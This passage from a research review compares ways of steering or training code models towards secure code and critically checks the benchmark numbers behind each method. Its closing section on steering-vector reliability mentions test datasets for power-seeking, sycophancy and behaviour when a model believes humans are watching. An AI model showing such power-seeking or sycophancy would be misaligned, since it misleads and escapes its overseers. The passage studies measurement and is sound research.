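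On some prompts, SVEN did much worse than the averages suggest. Of the 91 prompts, 33 concern weakness types from SVEN's training data. On 11 of these, SVEN's security rate was at least as high as CodeGen's, but its secure-pass@1 was lower. On a prompt for a web page that greets the user by name, SVEN raised the security rate from 22.8% to 100%, but secure-pass@1 fell from 18% to 4%. On a prompt about unsubscribing an email address, secure-pass@1 fell by 74 points. SVEN often wrote incomplete database queries for that prompt. One was just `SELECT ?`, which is safe from SQL injection but doesn't look anything up. An earlier version of this prompt was the basis for He and Vechev's robustness test, so many of the programs behind that test's 100% security rate may not have worked.

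The sampling method mattered more than the prefix. Switching CodeGen from nucleus to beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 by nearly 8 points without any security training. Using a better model also raised the score. StarCoder2-3B, a newer model of similar size, scored 38.88% with nucleus sampling and no prefix.

Fu and colleagues got the best results with their own method, constrained beam sampling, which requires the program to include certain code, such as a check that an array index is in range, and forbids other code. This raised secure-pass@1 to 51.25% for CodeGen and 46.26% for SVEN. The comparison with SVEN is somewhat unequal, because Fu and colleagues wrote the constraints for each prompt knowing which flaw it might cause, while SVEN uses the same prefix for every prompt without this information.

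CodeGuard+ is also a harder test for SVEN than the original, because 58 of its prompts involve weakness types that He and Vechev didn't train the prefix on. With beam sampling, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 51.09% on the weakness types it was trained on and 27.88% on the others. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that prefix tuning doesn't generalise. But they don't give the unmodified CodeGen's scores for the two groups, so the second group may contain harder tasks.

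### SafeCoder and the move to fine-tuning

Vechev's group at ETH Zurich later switched from prefixes to changing the model's weights. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which adds security examples to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. The group trained all the weights of models with up to 3 billion parameters and used LoRA for those with 7 billion.

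SafeCoder's training makes the security-relevant tokens in a secure program more likely and uses an "unlikelihood" loss to make those in the vulnerable version of the same program less likely. Instead of using a KL loss to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, as SVEN does, SafeCoder includes ordinary requests in the same training run, with 5 to 12 times as many of them as security examples.

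Checking commits by hand had limited SVEN to nine weakness types, so He and colleagues automated this step. They started with 145 million GitHub commits and kept about 150,000 whose messages and size suggested a security fix. CodeQL could analyse the code for 25,000 of these. In 1,211 of those, it found a flaw before the commit and none afterwards. After removing bad examples and thinning out the most common types, they had 465 pairs covering 23 weakness types in six programming languages. They added these to SVEN's data.

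He and colleagues tested six models on 60 scenarios, including SVEN's 18. Ordinary instruction tuning gave security rates of 59–70%, and adding SafeCoder raised them to 89–93%. They describe this as security "for free", but HumanEval pass@1 fell on all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, which is close to the range for SVEN's prefixes on CodeGen. The relative losses were smaller on most of the models because they already solved more problems. The security scenarios again had no unit tests, so the objection that Fu and colleagues raised about SVEN applies to SafeCoder too. CodeQL both selected the new training examples and graded the results, which may favour code that satisfies CodeQL over code that is safe.

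SafeCoder's effects were uneven as well. On StarCoder-1B, it brought the security rate to 100% in most scenarios. But the rate fell from 81% to 5% in a scenario about SQL injection in Go, and from 97% to 3% in one about weak cryptography in Python. When trained without SafeCoder's newly collected data, the model scored 100% and 93% on these two scenarios. The new data therefore seem to have caused both failures, even though they raised the average over all scenarios from 74.1% to 92.1%.

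SafeCoder fine-tunes the model's weights, but this did not solve SVEN's problem of generalising to weakness types absent from the training data. On those types, the rate of secure code changed little for three of the four models tested, going from 61.4% to 57.4% on StarCoder-1B, from 49.3% to 50.4% on CodeLlama-7B and from 63.3% to 62.8% on Phi-2. It rose from 57.7% to 67.4% on Mistral-7B.

The paper compares SafeCoder directly with SVEN on StarCoder-1B and Phi-2, using the same data for both. He and colleagues tried SVEN with eight weights for the KL loss. Higher weights preserved more correctness but gave less security, and no setting matched SafeCoder on both. However, they applied SVEN's losses to all the model's parameters instead of training a prefix. The experiment therefore suggests that SafeCoder's way of training is better than SVEN's, but it doesn't test whether a prefix is better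 or worse than fine-tuning.

One of their experiments does measure how much results vary with the random seed. They trained StarCoder-1B from five different seeds on the data as collected, then did the same after duplicating examples of rare combinations of weakness type and language until each combination had at least 20. The duplication raised the average security rate and made the five models more alike. The spread between fine-tuned models therefore depends partly on how balanced the training data are, and the same may be true of prefixes.

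### Reworded prompts and the 2026 re-test

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested the released versions of SVEN and SafeCoder with altered prompts. GPT-4o rewrote the comments in the code, either as a beginner's informal questions or with the security advice reversed, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". The paper measured the security rate the same way the SVEN and SafeCoder papers had.

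With the original prompts, SVEN's rate on the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen was 93.7%. It fell by about 9 points with the beginner's questions and by 13.1 with the reversed advice. SafeCoder's rate on CodeLlama-7B fell from 89.0% to 86.3% with the beginner's questions and to 80.6% with the reversed advice. The reversed advice is a strange test of reliability, because a model that leaves out input validation is following the advice. The beginner's questions are closer to what a real user might write, and SafeCoder's rate fell less than SVEN's on them. Even so, SVEN's rate stayed near 85%, well above the 59.1% that He and Vechev had measured for CodeGen without a prefix.

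Tessa and colleagues also ran SVEN and SafeCoder on 67 Python tasks from CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose unit tests check security as well as function. CodeQL found no flaw in 66.3% of the outputs expected from SVEN, but only 5.8% passed the unit tests. For SafeCoder, the figures were 64.8% and 3.0%. Many of the programs did not run at all, and both methods sometimes produced no output.

These pass rates are very low, but it is unclear whether SVEN or SafeCoder caused the failures, because Tessa and colleagues did not run the unmodified models on the same tasks. The unmodified 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen might also have done badly, since it solves only 14% of HumanEval problems on the first try.

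The numbers also have problems. Tessa and colleagues report that 7.0% of SVEN's outputs and 10.2% of SafeCoder's passed every check, including the unit tests, which is impossible if only 5.8% and 3.0% passed the unit tests. The higher figures almost exactly match the shares that GPT-4o, one of the other judges, rated secure, so the calculation may have left out the unit tests. The HumanEval scores for SVEN all match those in the 2023 paper exactly, so they don't appear to have been measured independently. Tessa and colleagues also used a single seed, reasoning that the released models produce the same output every time. With random sampling, this is true only if the seed stays the same.

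The study does support one conclusion of Fu and colleagues, that a static analyser often passes code that doesn't work. CodeGuard+ is the better source for the size of SVEN's effect because it includes the unmodified CodeGen and repeats the sampling.

### Prefix tuning and prompt tuning

Prompt tuning is a simpler variant of prefix tuning that trains only the embeddings of the extra positions. *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on four code models, using ten extra positions for each method.

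They collected C programs in which CodeQL had found flaws and repaired them with automatic rules, such as adding a check after each memory allocation. This gave them 33,975 training programs, many times more than SVEN had. They trained the models only on the repaired programs, whereas SVEN also trains on the vulnerable versions.

The test had 68 prompts, with one program for each. The table shows how many of the programs that compiled had no flaw according to CodeQL.

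| Model | Original | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 10 of 21 | 27 of 38 | 18 of 35 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 22 of 39 | 25 of 39 | 21 of 36 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 20 of 32 | 36 of 52 | 36 of 51 |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 19 of 35 | 26 of 30 | 43 of 54 |

Neither method was consistently better. Prompt tuning did better on both CodeGen models, while prefix tuning produced many more clean programs on the larger StarCoder2. Chae and colleagues recommend choosing the method by model family, but they tested only four models with one program per prompt, which is weak evidence for such a rule.

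Some of the improvement also comes from writing C that compiles more often, which has little to do with security. This was the main effect of prefix tuning on the smaller CodeGen, where the number of clean programs rose from 10 to 18 but the share of compiled programs that were clean barely changed, from 48% to 51%. On the larger StarCoder2, that share rose from 54% to 80%, so prefix tuning seems to have improved security there as well.

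Chae and colleagues did not run the programs to see whether they worked. They also did not test LoRA or full fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether prefixes are a good alternative to changing the weights.

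## Can adding vectors to activations make generated code safer?

Researchers have made models write safer code by adding fixed vectors to their activations, but the benefit varies greatly between models and between types of flaw. A fixed vector helps only if the same shift makes safe code more likely in many programs. SVEN's prefixes don't depend on this, because they could work through many small changes that differ between programs.

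### One vector for every kind of flaw

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version, a single mean-difference vector for code security in general. Their method, SCS-Code, computes the vector from multiple-choice questions, as contrastive activation addition does. In each question, the model chooses between a secure and a vulnerable program for the same task. The researchers used 50 pairs of Python programs because the full set of more than 400 pairs gave almost the same vector.

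They steer at the layer where the vector changes the most answers to these questions, which is layer 12 or 13 for most models. They add the vector with α = 1 at every token, including prompt tokens. Because the shift is the same for every token, a developer could store it as a bias in that layer and get the same results.

Choosing between two finished programs is a different task from writing one, so it wasn't obvious that this vector would help. Wendlinger and colleagues tested it on the 91 prompts of CodeGuard+, using the same unit tests and static analysers as Fu and colleagues. The table gives percentages before and after steering, averaged over ten runs. The last column is pass@1 minus secure-pass@1.

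| Model | secure-pass@1 | pass@1 | Working but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 33.0 → 34.9 | 52.9 → 53.1 | 19.9 → 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.7 → 52.9 | 75.9 → 78.8 | 26.2 → 25.9 |
| Mistral, 7B | 44.2 → 48.7 | 73.2 → 76.5 | 29.0 → 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 52.8 → 60.3 | 80.3 → 84.4 | 27.5 → 24.1 |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 42.1 → 48.2 | 68.1 → 65.7 | 26.0 → 17.5 |
| StarCoder2, 7B | 45.5 → 46.4 | 73.0 → 72.9 | 27.5 → 26.5 |

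Secure-pass@1 rose on all six models, by 0.9 to 7.5 points, but for different reasons. On Llama 3.1, more programs worked, while the share that worked but had a flagged flaw hardly changed. CodeLlama wrote slightly fewer working programs, but far fewer of them had a flagged flaw. The vector improved security on CodeLlama and mostly correctness on Llama 3.1, even though the researchers built it the same way for both.

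They also computed a vector for functional correctness, using working programs and copies with small bugs. Its cosine similarity with the security vector was 0.02 on Llama 3.1 and 0.30 on StarCoder2. Correctness rose by 2.9 points on Llama 3.1 but did not improve on StarCoder2, so the larger overlap did not bring a larger gain.

In control experiments on Llama 3.1, adding random vectors of the same length left secure-pass@1 at 49.0%, close to the unsteered 49.7%, so the choice of direction does matter. But subtracting the security vector, which should have lowered the score, raised it slightly, to 50.6%. Subtracting it also raised the score on CodeLlama, but lowered it on the other four models, as expected.

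Stronger steering brought back the problem that Fu and colleagues found with SVEN. When Wendlinger and colleagues raised α from 1 to 3 on Llama 3.1, the security rate rose from 66.5% to 67.4%, but secure-pass@1 fell from 52.9% to 48.4%, lower than without steering.

The paper also concludes that models are often "aware" of flaws as they write them, but the evidence is weak. In one example, the activations aligned with the security vector while the model processed a secure password function, and pointed the other way for a version that used MD5, an outdated hash function. In a second experiment, the model read flawed programs from a dataset, and a linear classifier used its activations to tell four groups of flaws apart. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.41 at layer 1 and 0.72 at layer 14. The activations evidently contain information about flaws in code the model has read,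 but this doesn't show that the model knows about a flaw while writing it.

### Comparison with constrained decoding and SafeCoder

The next table compares the secure-pass@1, in per cent, of SCS-Code with that of Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding and SafeCoder's fine-tuning. CWEval is a second benchmark, with more than 100 tasks in five programming languages. It tests security by running the programs, so a method can't do well merely by satisfying a static analyser.

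| Benchmark | Model | Unsteered | SCS-Code | Alternative | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | Llama 3.1 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 59.2 (constrained decoding) | 61.6 |
| CodeGuard+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 52.8 | 60.3 | 62.4 (constrained decoding) | 63.5 |
| CodeGuard+ | CodeLlama | 42.1 | 48.2 | 25.5 (SafeCoder) | 28.3 |
| CodeGuard+ | Mistral | 44.2 | 48.7 | 49.0 (SafeCoder) | 50.0 |
| CWEval | Llama 3.1 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 15.9 (constrained decoding) | 17.4 |
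| CWEval | DeepSeek-Coder | 16.8 | 20.1 | 19.2 (constrained decoding) | 19.7 |
| CWEval | CodeLlama | 19.0 | 20.1 | 4.6 (SafeCoder) | 5.4 |
| CWEval | Mistral | 17.0 | 18.9 | 12.1 (SafeCoder) | 13.7 |

Constrained decoding did better than steering on CodeGuard+, where it used hand-written constraints for each prompt, and combining the two did better still. On CWEval, steering alone scored slightly higher than constrained decoding on both models. The CWEval result is more useful to developers, who won't have hand-written constraints for every new task.

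The paper's comparison with SafeCoder appears to misreport SCS-Code's secure-pass@1 on Mistral as 42.2%. All four scores in that row match CodeLlama's unsteered scores to within 0.1 points, and the paper's main results give 48.7% instead. With that score, SCS-Code would be nearly equal to SafeCoder on Mistral rather than well behind it.

On CodeLlama, SafeCoder's pass@1 on CodeGuard+ was only 35%, about half that of the unmodified model. Some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar format, because SafeCoder trains models to answer requests, while CodeGuard+ tests how well they continue unfinished programs.

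Wendlinger and colleagues also tried starting each program with a comment that stressed security. With the comment, StarCoder2's security rate was 81.7%, but its secure-pass@1 was 13.7%. The model often wrote only more comments, in which the analysers found no flaws.

### Finding the heads that affect security

SCS-Code shifts the whole residual stream. Yan and Yao instead wanted to edit only the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that influence whether its code is safe, and they did this separately for each of five weakness types. They looked for those parts using head knockout, which sets one attention head's output to zero at every token of an answer.

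In this test, the model processes a safe program and its vulnerable partner without generating any code, and the researchers average the log-probabilities it assigns to each program's tokens. Suppose the averages are −0.50 for the safe program and −0.60 for the vulnerable one, a margin of 0.10 in favour of the safe code. Switching off one head changes them to −0.53 and −0.58, which shrinks the margin to 0.05. The head's effect is the change in the margin, −0.05, so the head normally promotes safe code. Averaging each head's effect over many pairs gives a causal ranking of the heads.

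They also ranked heads by how accurately a linear probe could tell safe code from vulnerable code using each head's output. Among the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with causal effect, with a rank correlation between −0.07 and 0.02 for every weakness type. The head with the largest causal effect never ranked higher than 64th by probe accuracy.

This fits the distinction between prediction and control, but the correlations probably make the two properties look less related than they are. Yan and Yao ran the knockout only on the top quarter of the model's 1,024 heads by probe accuracy, which narrows the range of accuracies. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so the ranking of the heads may be largely noise. For faulty certificate checks, probes on 960 heads reached 65%, so the best 256 may hardly differ in accuracy. In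 either case, a correlation is hard to detect.

As a more direct test, they added mean-difference safety vectors to the heads with the most accurate probes, and then to the heads with the largest causal effects. They measured the share of programs that CodeQL flagged and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each program was functionally correct. Across the five weakness types, the flagged share fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points with the heads chosen by probe accuracy and 20.8 points with those chosen by causal effect.

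The causally ranked heads lose their advantage when correctness is also counted. Yan and Yao give each method a joint score by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share without a flagged flaw. Averaged over the five types, the score was 32.3 without steering and 42.2 with either choice of heads. Steering the causally ranked heads produced safer code but fewer correct programs than steering the other heads. Adding a vector to the whole residual stream at a single layer scored 43.6, so finding the causal heads brought no overall benefit when only a safety vector was used.

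The joint score can also differ from secure-pass@1, the share of programs that are both correct and safe. If half the programs are correct and half are safe, the joint score is 25, but secure-pass@1 could be anything from 0% to 50%. The joint score is the product of the two rates, so it equals secure-pass@1 only if correctness and safety are independent.

### A second vector for correctness

Yan and Yao address the loss of correctness with DuoSteer, which adds a correctness vector alongside the safety vector. To build the correctness vector, they ran the model with safety steering, kept the programs that CodeQL passed, and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, producing about 400 pairs per weakness type. Both programs in a pair are safe according to CodeQL, so the difference between them should mainly reflect correctness. Yan and Yao used a second round of knockouts to identify the heads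 that matter for correctness. DuoSteer adds each vector to its own group of heads at its own strength, and heads in both groups receive the sum of the two scaled vectors.

DuoSteer uses one vector for safety and another for correctness, so the strength of each can be set separately. Its average joint score was 57.9. The DuoSteer paper also tested a simpler method with a single vector for both properties, computed by subtracting activations for vulnerable, incorrect programs from activations for safe, correct ones. That method's average joint score was 32.1, no better than the unsteered model's. At strengths above 3, the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or other broken output.

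Results differ greatly between weakness types, which the average doesn't show. The table also includes Yan and Yao's security hints, which came from *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on whether warning a model about likely flaws prevents them. All figures are percentages.

| Weakness type | Flagged: unsteered | Flagged: hints | Flagged: DuoSteer | Correct: unsteered | Correct: hints | Correct: DuoSteer |
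|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 64.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 15.7 | 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9 | 15.7 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0 | 25.5 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 27.5 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9 | 21.4 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| Faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 33.3 | 60.8 |

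The best result was for unsafe deserialisation, in which a program may run an attacker's code while turning untrusted stored data back into objects. CodeQL flagged 33 of the 51 programs without steering and none with DuoSteer, which also produced many more correct programs. Steering did more harm than good for path traversal, where the number of flagged programs fell only from 23 to 21 out of 70 and correctness dropped by 11.5 points.

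For certificate checks, the safety vector alone raised correctness by 19.6 points but made the code slightly less safe, even though it was meant to make code safer. Adding the correctness vector did not change the scores.

Yan and Yao suggest that a vector works better when the safe programs in its training pairs all fix the flaw in a similar way. About 71% of the deserialisation pairs replace a dangerous function with a safe one. Most path traversal pairs have no single recognisable fix, because the safe program may check the path, restrict the folder or avoid user-supplied file names. Averaging such different changes may leave little that applies to a new program. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five weakness types. Code injection doesn't fit it well, because most of its pairs also replace a dangerous function, yet steering helped much less.

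The paper's abstract reports that DuoSteer reduced the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9 points, but the results by weakness type average 26.1. The discrepancy may come from a sign error, since counting the 1.9-point increase for certificate checks as a decrease gives 26.9.

### How much of DuoSteer's gain would a developer get?

The main results probably overstate DuoSteer's performance somewhat, because Yan and Yao chose its settings on the same questions they used to evaluate it. They tried five strengths and four numbers of heads. Since each vector has its own strength, a full search would cover 100 combinations, and with only 51 to 70 test questions per weakness type, some combinations would do well by luck.

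They therefore repeated the test with settings chosen on 100 other pairs per type. The average joint score fell only slightly, from 57.9 to 55.0. The score for deserialisation stayed at 94.1, but the already small gain for code injection shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9, and path traversal scored 6.9 points lower than without steering.

The way the model picks tokens made a larger difference. The main test always took the most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, DuoSteer's joint score for deserialisation fell to 39.6, which was less than half the earlier score but still 29.9 points above the unsteered model. The score for cross-site scripting fell much less, from 79.1 to 74.1.

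Three of the weakness types had unit tests, and the results broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's judgements. With DuoSteer, the share of programs that passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for deserialisation but fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting. For path traversal and certificate checks, only GPT-4.1 assessed correctness.

Repeating the DuoSteer procedure on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model trained specifically for code, also improved the joint score on all five types, though the gains were mostly smaller. For deserialisation, the flagged share fell from 35.3% to 11.8%, and the joint score rose by 14.0 points, compared with 73.3 in the original experiment.

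DuoSteer scored higher than the hints on the joint measure for every weakness type, including with the settings chosen in advance. The hints prevented more path traversal and code injection flaws, but they made the model write many more programs that didn't work. This was worst for deserialisation, where only 8 of 51 programs were correct. Someone who cares only about avoiding flaws might still prefer the hints for path traversal, and using hints doesn't require access to the model's activations.

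### Correcting only the tokens that need it

DuoSteer requires the operator to know which flaw a program might contain, since every weakness type has its own vectors, heads and strengths. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make this choice automatically. The method trains a linear probe and a correction vector for each type of vulnerability. At every token, all the probes read the model's activations, and whenever one predicts vulnerable code, the program adds the correction for that type:

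h ← h + α(t) · vⱼ, if probe j predicts vulnerable code

The strength α(t) can vary from token to token. If no probe predicts a flaw, the activation doesn't change, so steering need not make safe parts of a program less correct. Each correction is either on or off, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method, which also sets its strength for each token, increases it gradually with the measured activation.

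This design sensibly uses probes to decide when to edit. A probe can be a good guide to that even though Yan and Yao's results suggest that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which heads to edit. However, if a probe wrongly flags 5% of tokens, a 200-token program gets about ten unnecessary corrections, and one wrong token can break a program. The algorithm also applies the corrections in sequence, so each probe reads activations that earlier corrections may have changed, and the order of the probes could affect the result.

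### One direction for ten cryptographic mistakes

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and looked for one direction that would prevent many kinds of mistakes. They studied ten ways of misusing cryptographic functions, such as choosing an RSA key that is too short, hashing data with SHA-1, or using predictable values where an attacker must not be able to guess them.

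They built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The programs in each pair do the same task and differ only in one cryptographic choice, which is secure in one program and a misuse in the other. To get a repair vector, they averaged the activations over each program and subtracted the misuse average from the secure one. The contrast is much cleaner than in Yan and Yao's pairs, where the safe program was often a complete rewrite.

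Repair vectors for the same mistake in different languages were fairly similar, with average cosines of 0.61 to 0.69 on the five models tested. Those for different mistakes in the same language had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13. Within each model, the group with the longest vectors had an average length 14 to 23 times that of the group with the shortest, so a plain average would mostly reflect a few kinds of repair. CrypSteer, the method the paper introduces, first scales every repair vector to length one. It then applies PCA without subtracting the mean and picks a component that points towards the secure version for as many of the ten mistakes as possible.

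On repairs that had played no part in finding the direction, the average cosine with it was 0.32 to 0.34. This sounds like evidence for a common security direction, but it could arise without one. Take ten repair directions u₁ to u₁₀, all of length one and all at right angles to each other. Their average has length 1/√10, and its dot product with each of them is 1/10, so

cosine = (1/10) / (1/√10) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

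Ten unrelated repairs would therefore each be somewhat aligned with their average. A better test is to leave one mistake out when computing the direction and see whether steering still prevents it. If the repairs were unrelated, steering wouldn't prevent the omitted mistake.

Lu and colleagues ran this test as well as the main one. Each model wrote 30 programs for each of 200 prompts. A program counted as secure if it followed the rule for the relevant mistake. It counted as valid if it compiled or parsed and also contained the required operations, which is a looser standard than passing unit tests. The table gives percentages before and after steering.

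| Model | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 → 77.1 | 72.7 → 69.5 | 47.5 → 57.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 → 56.7 | 37.9 → 39.3 | 21.3 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 → 67.0 | 74.7 → 72.0 | 44.8 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 → 69.5 | 73.8 → 72.2 | 50.6 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 → 68.7 | 89.1 → 86.9 | 55.8 → 60.9 |

The share of secure programs rose by 5.3 to 15.0 points. When the direction came only from the other nine mistakes, the gains were still 3.9 to 13.2 points. So the repairs have something in common that affects what the models write, even though their directions are quite different. It is unknown whether this holds beyond cryptography. Choosing a longer key and checking a file path may have much less in common than two cryptographic repairs do.

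The shared direction also produced more programs that were both secure and valid than vectors made separately for each mistake and language, although the difference on DeepSeek-Coder was under 0.1 points. This is unexpected, since a specialised vector should fit its own mistake better. Lu and colleagues suggest that combining many repairs cancels out details of the particular programs. PCA contributes little to this advantage, since averaging the rescaled repair vectors came within about one point of CrypSteer on every model and did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B.

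They also used SCS-Code's multiple-choice procedure to build a vector from the same cryptographic programs. At the same layer and strength, CrypSteer produced more programs that were both secure and valid on four of the five models, while the SCS-Code vector did better on Llama. On DeepSeek-Coder, the SCS-Code vector lowered the share of secure and valid programs from 55.8% to 55.0%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SCS-Code might have done better with a layer and strength chosen for it.

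### Similar arithmetic on the weights

The same subtraction can also be done with a model's weights. SecVecCoder, introduced by Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tunes one copy of a model towards secure code and another towards vulnerable code, using SVEN's 803 pairs. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, each with as many numbers as the model has weights:

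τ₊ = W(secure) − W(original)

τ₋ = W(vulnerable) − W(original)

The final model has the weights

W(original) + τ₊ − θτ₋

where θ sets how strongly to push away from vulnerable code. A developer can change θ without further training, but every new value requires a new set of weights. Suppose that a model had only two weights, and that τ₊ = (3, 2) and τ₋ = (3, −1). Both copies changed the first weight by 3, perhaps because both learned the general style of the training programs. With θ = 1 the total change is (0, 3), so the shared part cancels, much as it does when subtracting the activations of a contrastive pair.

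With ordinary fine-tuning, the two task vectors had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.77 on the six models tested, so the secure and vulnerable copies had changed in broadly similar ways. Wang and colleagues therefore used localized preference optimization, a training method that concentrates on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable programs differ. On the same data, the cosine similarities then ranged from −0.73 to 0.03, so the training method largely determined whether the vectors separated secure code from vulnerable code.

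SecVecCoder raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points on scenarios from CodeGuard+. SCS-Code's largest gain on that benchmark was 7.5 points, but the results aren't directly comparable because most of the models were different and SecVecCoder's main test used only 17 scenarios, covering the weakness types in its training data, while SCS-Code was tested on all 91 prompts. On 12 scenarios with other weakness types, SecVecCoder's gains reached 39.1 points, which suggests that it does more than memorise particular fixes.

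## Why does the same steering vector help on some inputs and backfire on others?

A steering vector can strengthen a behaviour on average and still weaken it on many individual inputs. In one set of multiple-choice tests covering 36 behaviours, steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. Here the behaviour, vector and strength stay the same and only the question changes, so this variation is separate from the differences between weakness types in secure code generation. The model receives the same shift αv every time, so the variation must come from how the rest of the network responds to it.

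### The effect on a single input

Researchers usually measure the effect on multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. A logit is a token's score before softmax. For each question, let

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(unwanted answer)

effect = m with steering − m without steering

An anti-steerable input is one with a negative effect, meaning that the vector moved the model away from the intended answer.

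Logits are better than probabilities for measuring the effect of steering, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. The same effect of 0.8 logits raises the probability of the wanted answer from 50% to 69% if the model was undecided, but only from 95% to 98% if it already favoured that answer.

Steering an anti-steerable input doesn't always change the model's answer. If m falls from 4 to 3.5, the model still strongly prefers the wanted answer. An input counts as anti-steerable whether m falls by 0.01 or by 3. But the negative effect isn't a result of random sampling, because researchers calculate the logits directly.

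A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still backfire on many inputs. Suppose that its effects on one behaviour follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Zero is then 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations below the mean, so the effect is negative on about 30% of inputs. With the same mean, that share would be 16% if the standard deviation were 0.8 and about 2% if it were 0.4. A paper that reported only the mean would describe all three vectors as equally successful.

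A steering vector with no systematic effect would have a mean effect near zero and would push about half of the inputs the wrong way. A backfire rate near 50% usually means that the vector is useless, not that it reliably has the opposite effect.

### Forty behaviours, two models

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say they are the first to analyse this variation input by input. They applied contrastive activation addition (CAA) to the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and the 14B chat version of Qwen 1.5. Their 40 datasets cover personality traits, political and religious views, power-seeking, sycophancy and other behaviours. A language model wrote most of the questions. For each behaviour, they built the vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer and tested the vector on the remaining 50%.

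They steered each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m as a function of α. They call the slope of this line steerability, and a question is anti-steerable if its slope is negative. The slope can differ from the effect at a single strength. For example, if subtracting the vector lowers m but adding it does nothing, the slope is still positive.

The slopes varied widely for every behaviour, and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. The slopes formed a single broad cluster for one kind of corrigibility, accepting a change to an equally harmless goal, but two separate clusters for a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was below zero.

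A poorly chosen layer doesn't seem to explain the failures. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the datasets with the worst results, and the best layer was unchanged for almost all of them. The general pattern also held when they changed the range of steering strengths.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The two models were less alike in how much the effect of steering varied between questions within a dataset, with a correlation of 0.47. Results from one model could therefore help an experimenter guess which behaviours will be hard to steer in another, but they would be a poorer guide to how consistent the effects will be.

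They also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompt changed. For a dataset about whether the model believes that humans are watching it, they added sentences such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the system prompt or the user's message. They steered with a vector built from prompts that lacked the sentence or contained its opposite. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But on average the vectors worked less well after the change, particularly on Qwen.

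### Seven ways to build the vector

If the contrastive pairs were simply poor examples of the behaviour, better prompts should produce a more reliable vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B with 36 of these datasets. They varied three ingredients of the texts used to build the vector:

- the answer letter at the end, as in ordinary CAA
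- an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour
- five sample questions with answers that do or don't show the behaviour.

Each prompt type uses an answer letter, an instruction, sample questions, or some combination of these, for seven types in total. Without an answer letter, the positive and negative texts differ only in the instruction or the sample questions. The researchers built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 plain questions with α = 1.

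All seven prompt types moved the model towards the intended behaviour on average, and none was clearly best. All seven also backfired often, with between 29% and 43% of the questions anti-steerable, depending on the prompt type. This share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. On the six most steerable behaviours, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of the questions were anti-steerable. On the six least steerable, the model moved the wrong way on about half of the questions, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

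Although the average effects were similar, the vectors often pointed in different directions. For the same behaviours, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this difference arises because the model is predicting the answer if the text doesn't yet contain the answer letter, but predicting what follows the answer if it does. The three prompt types that combined the letter with an instruction, sample questions or both gave fairly similar vectors, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.86.

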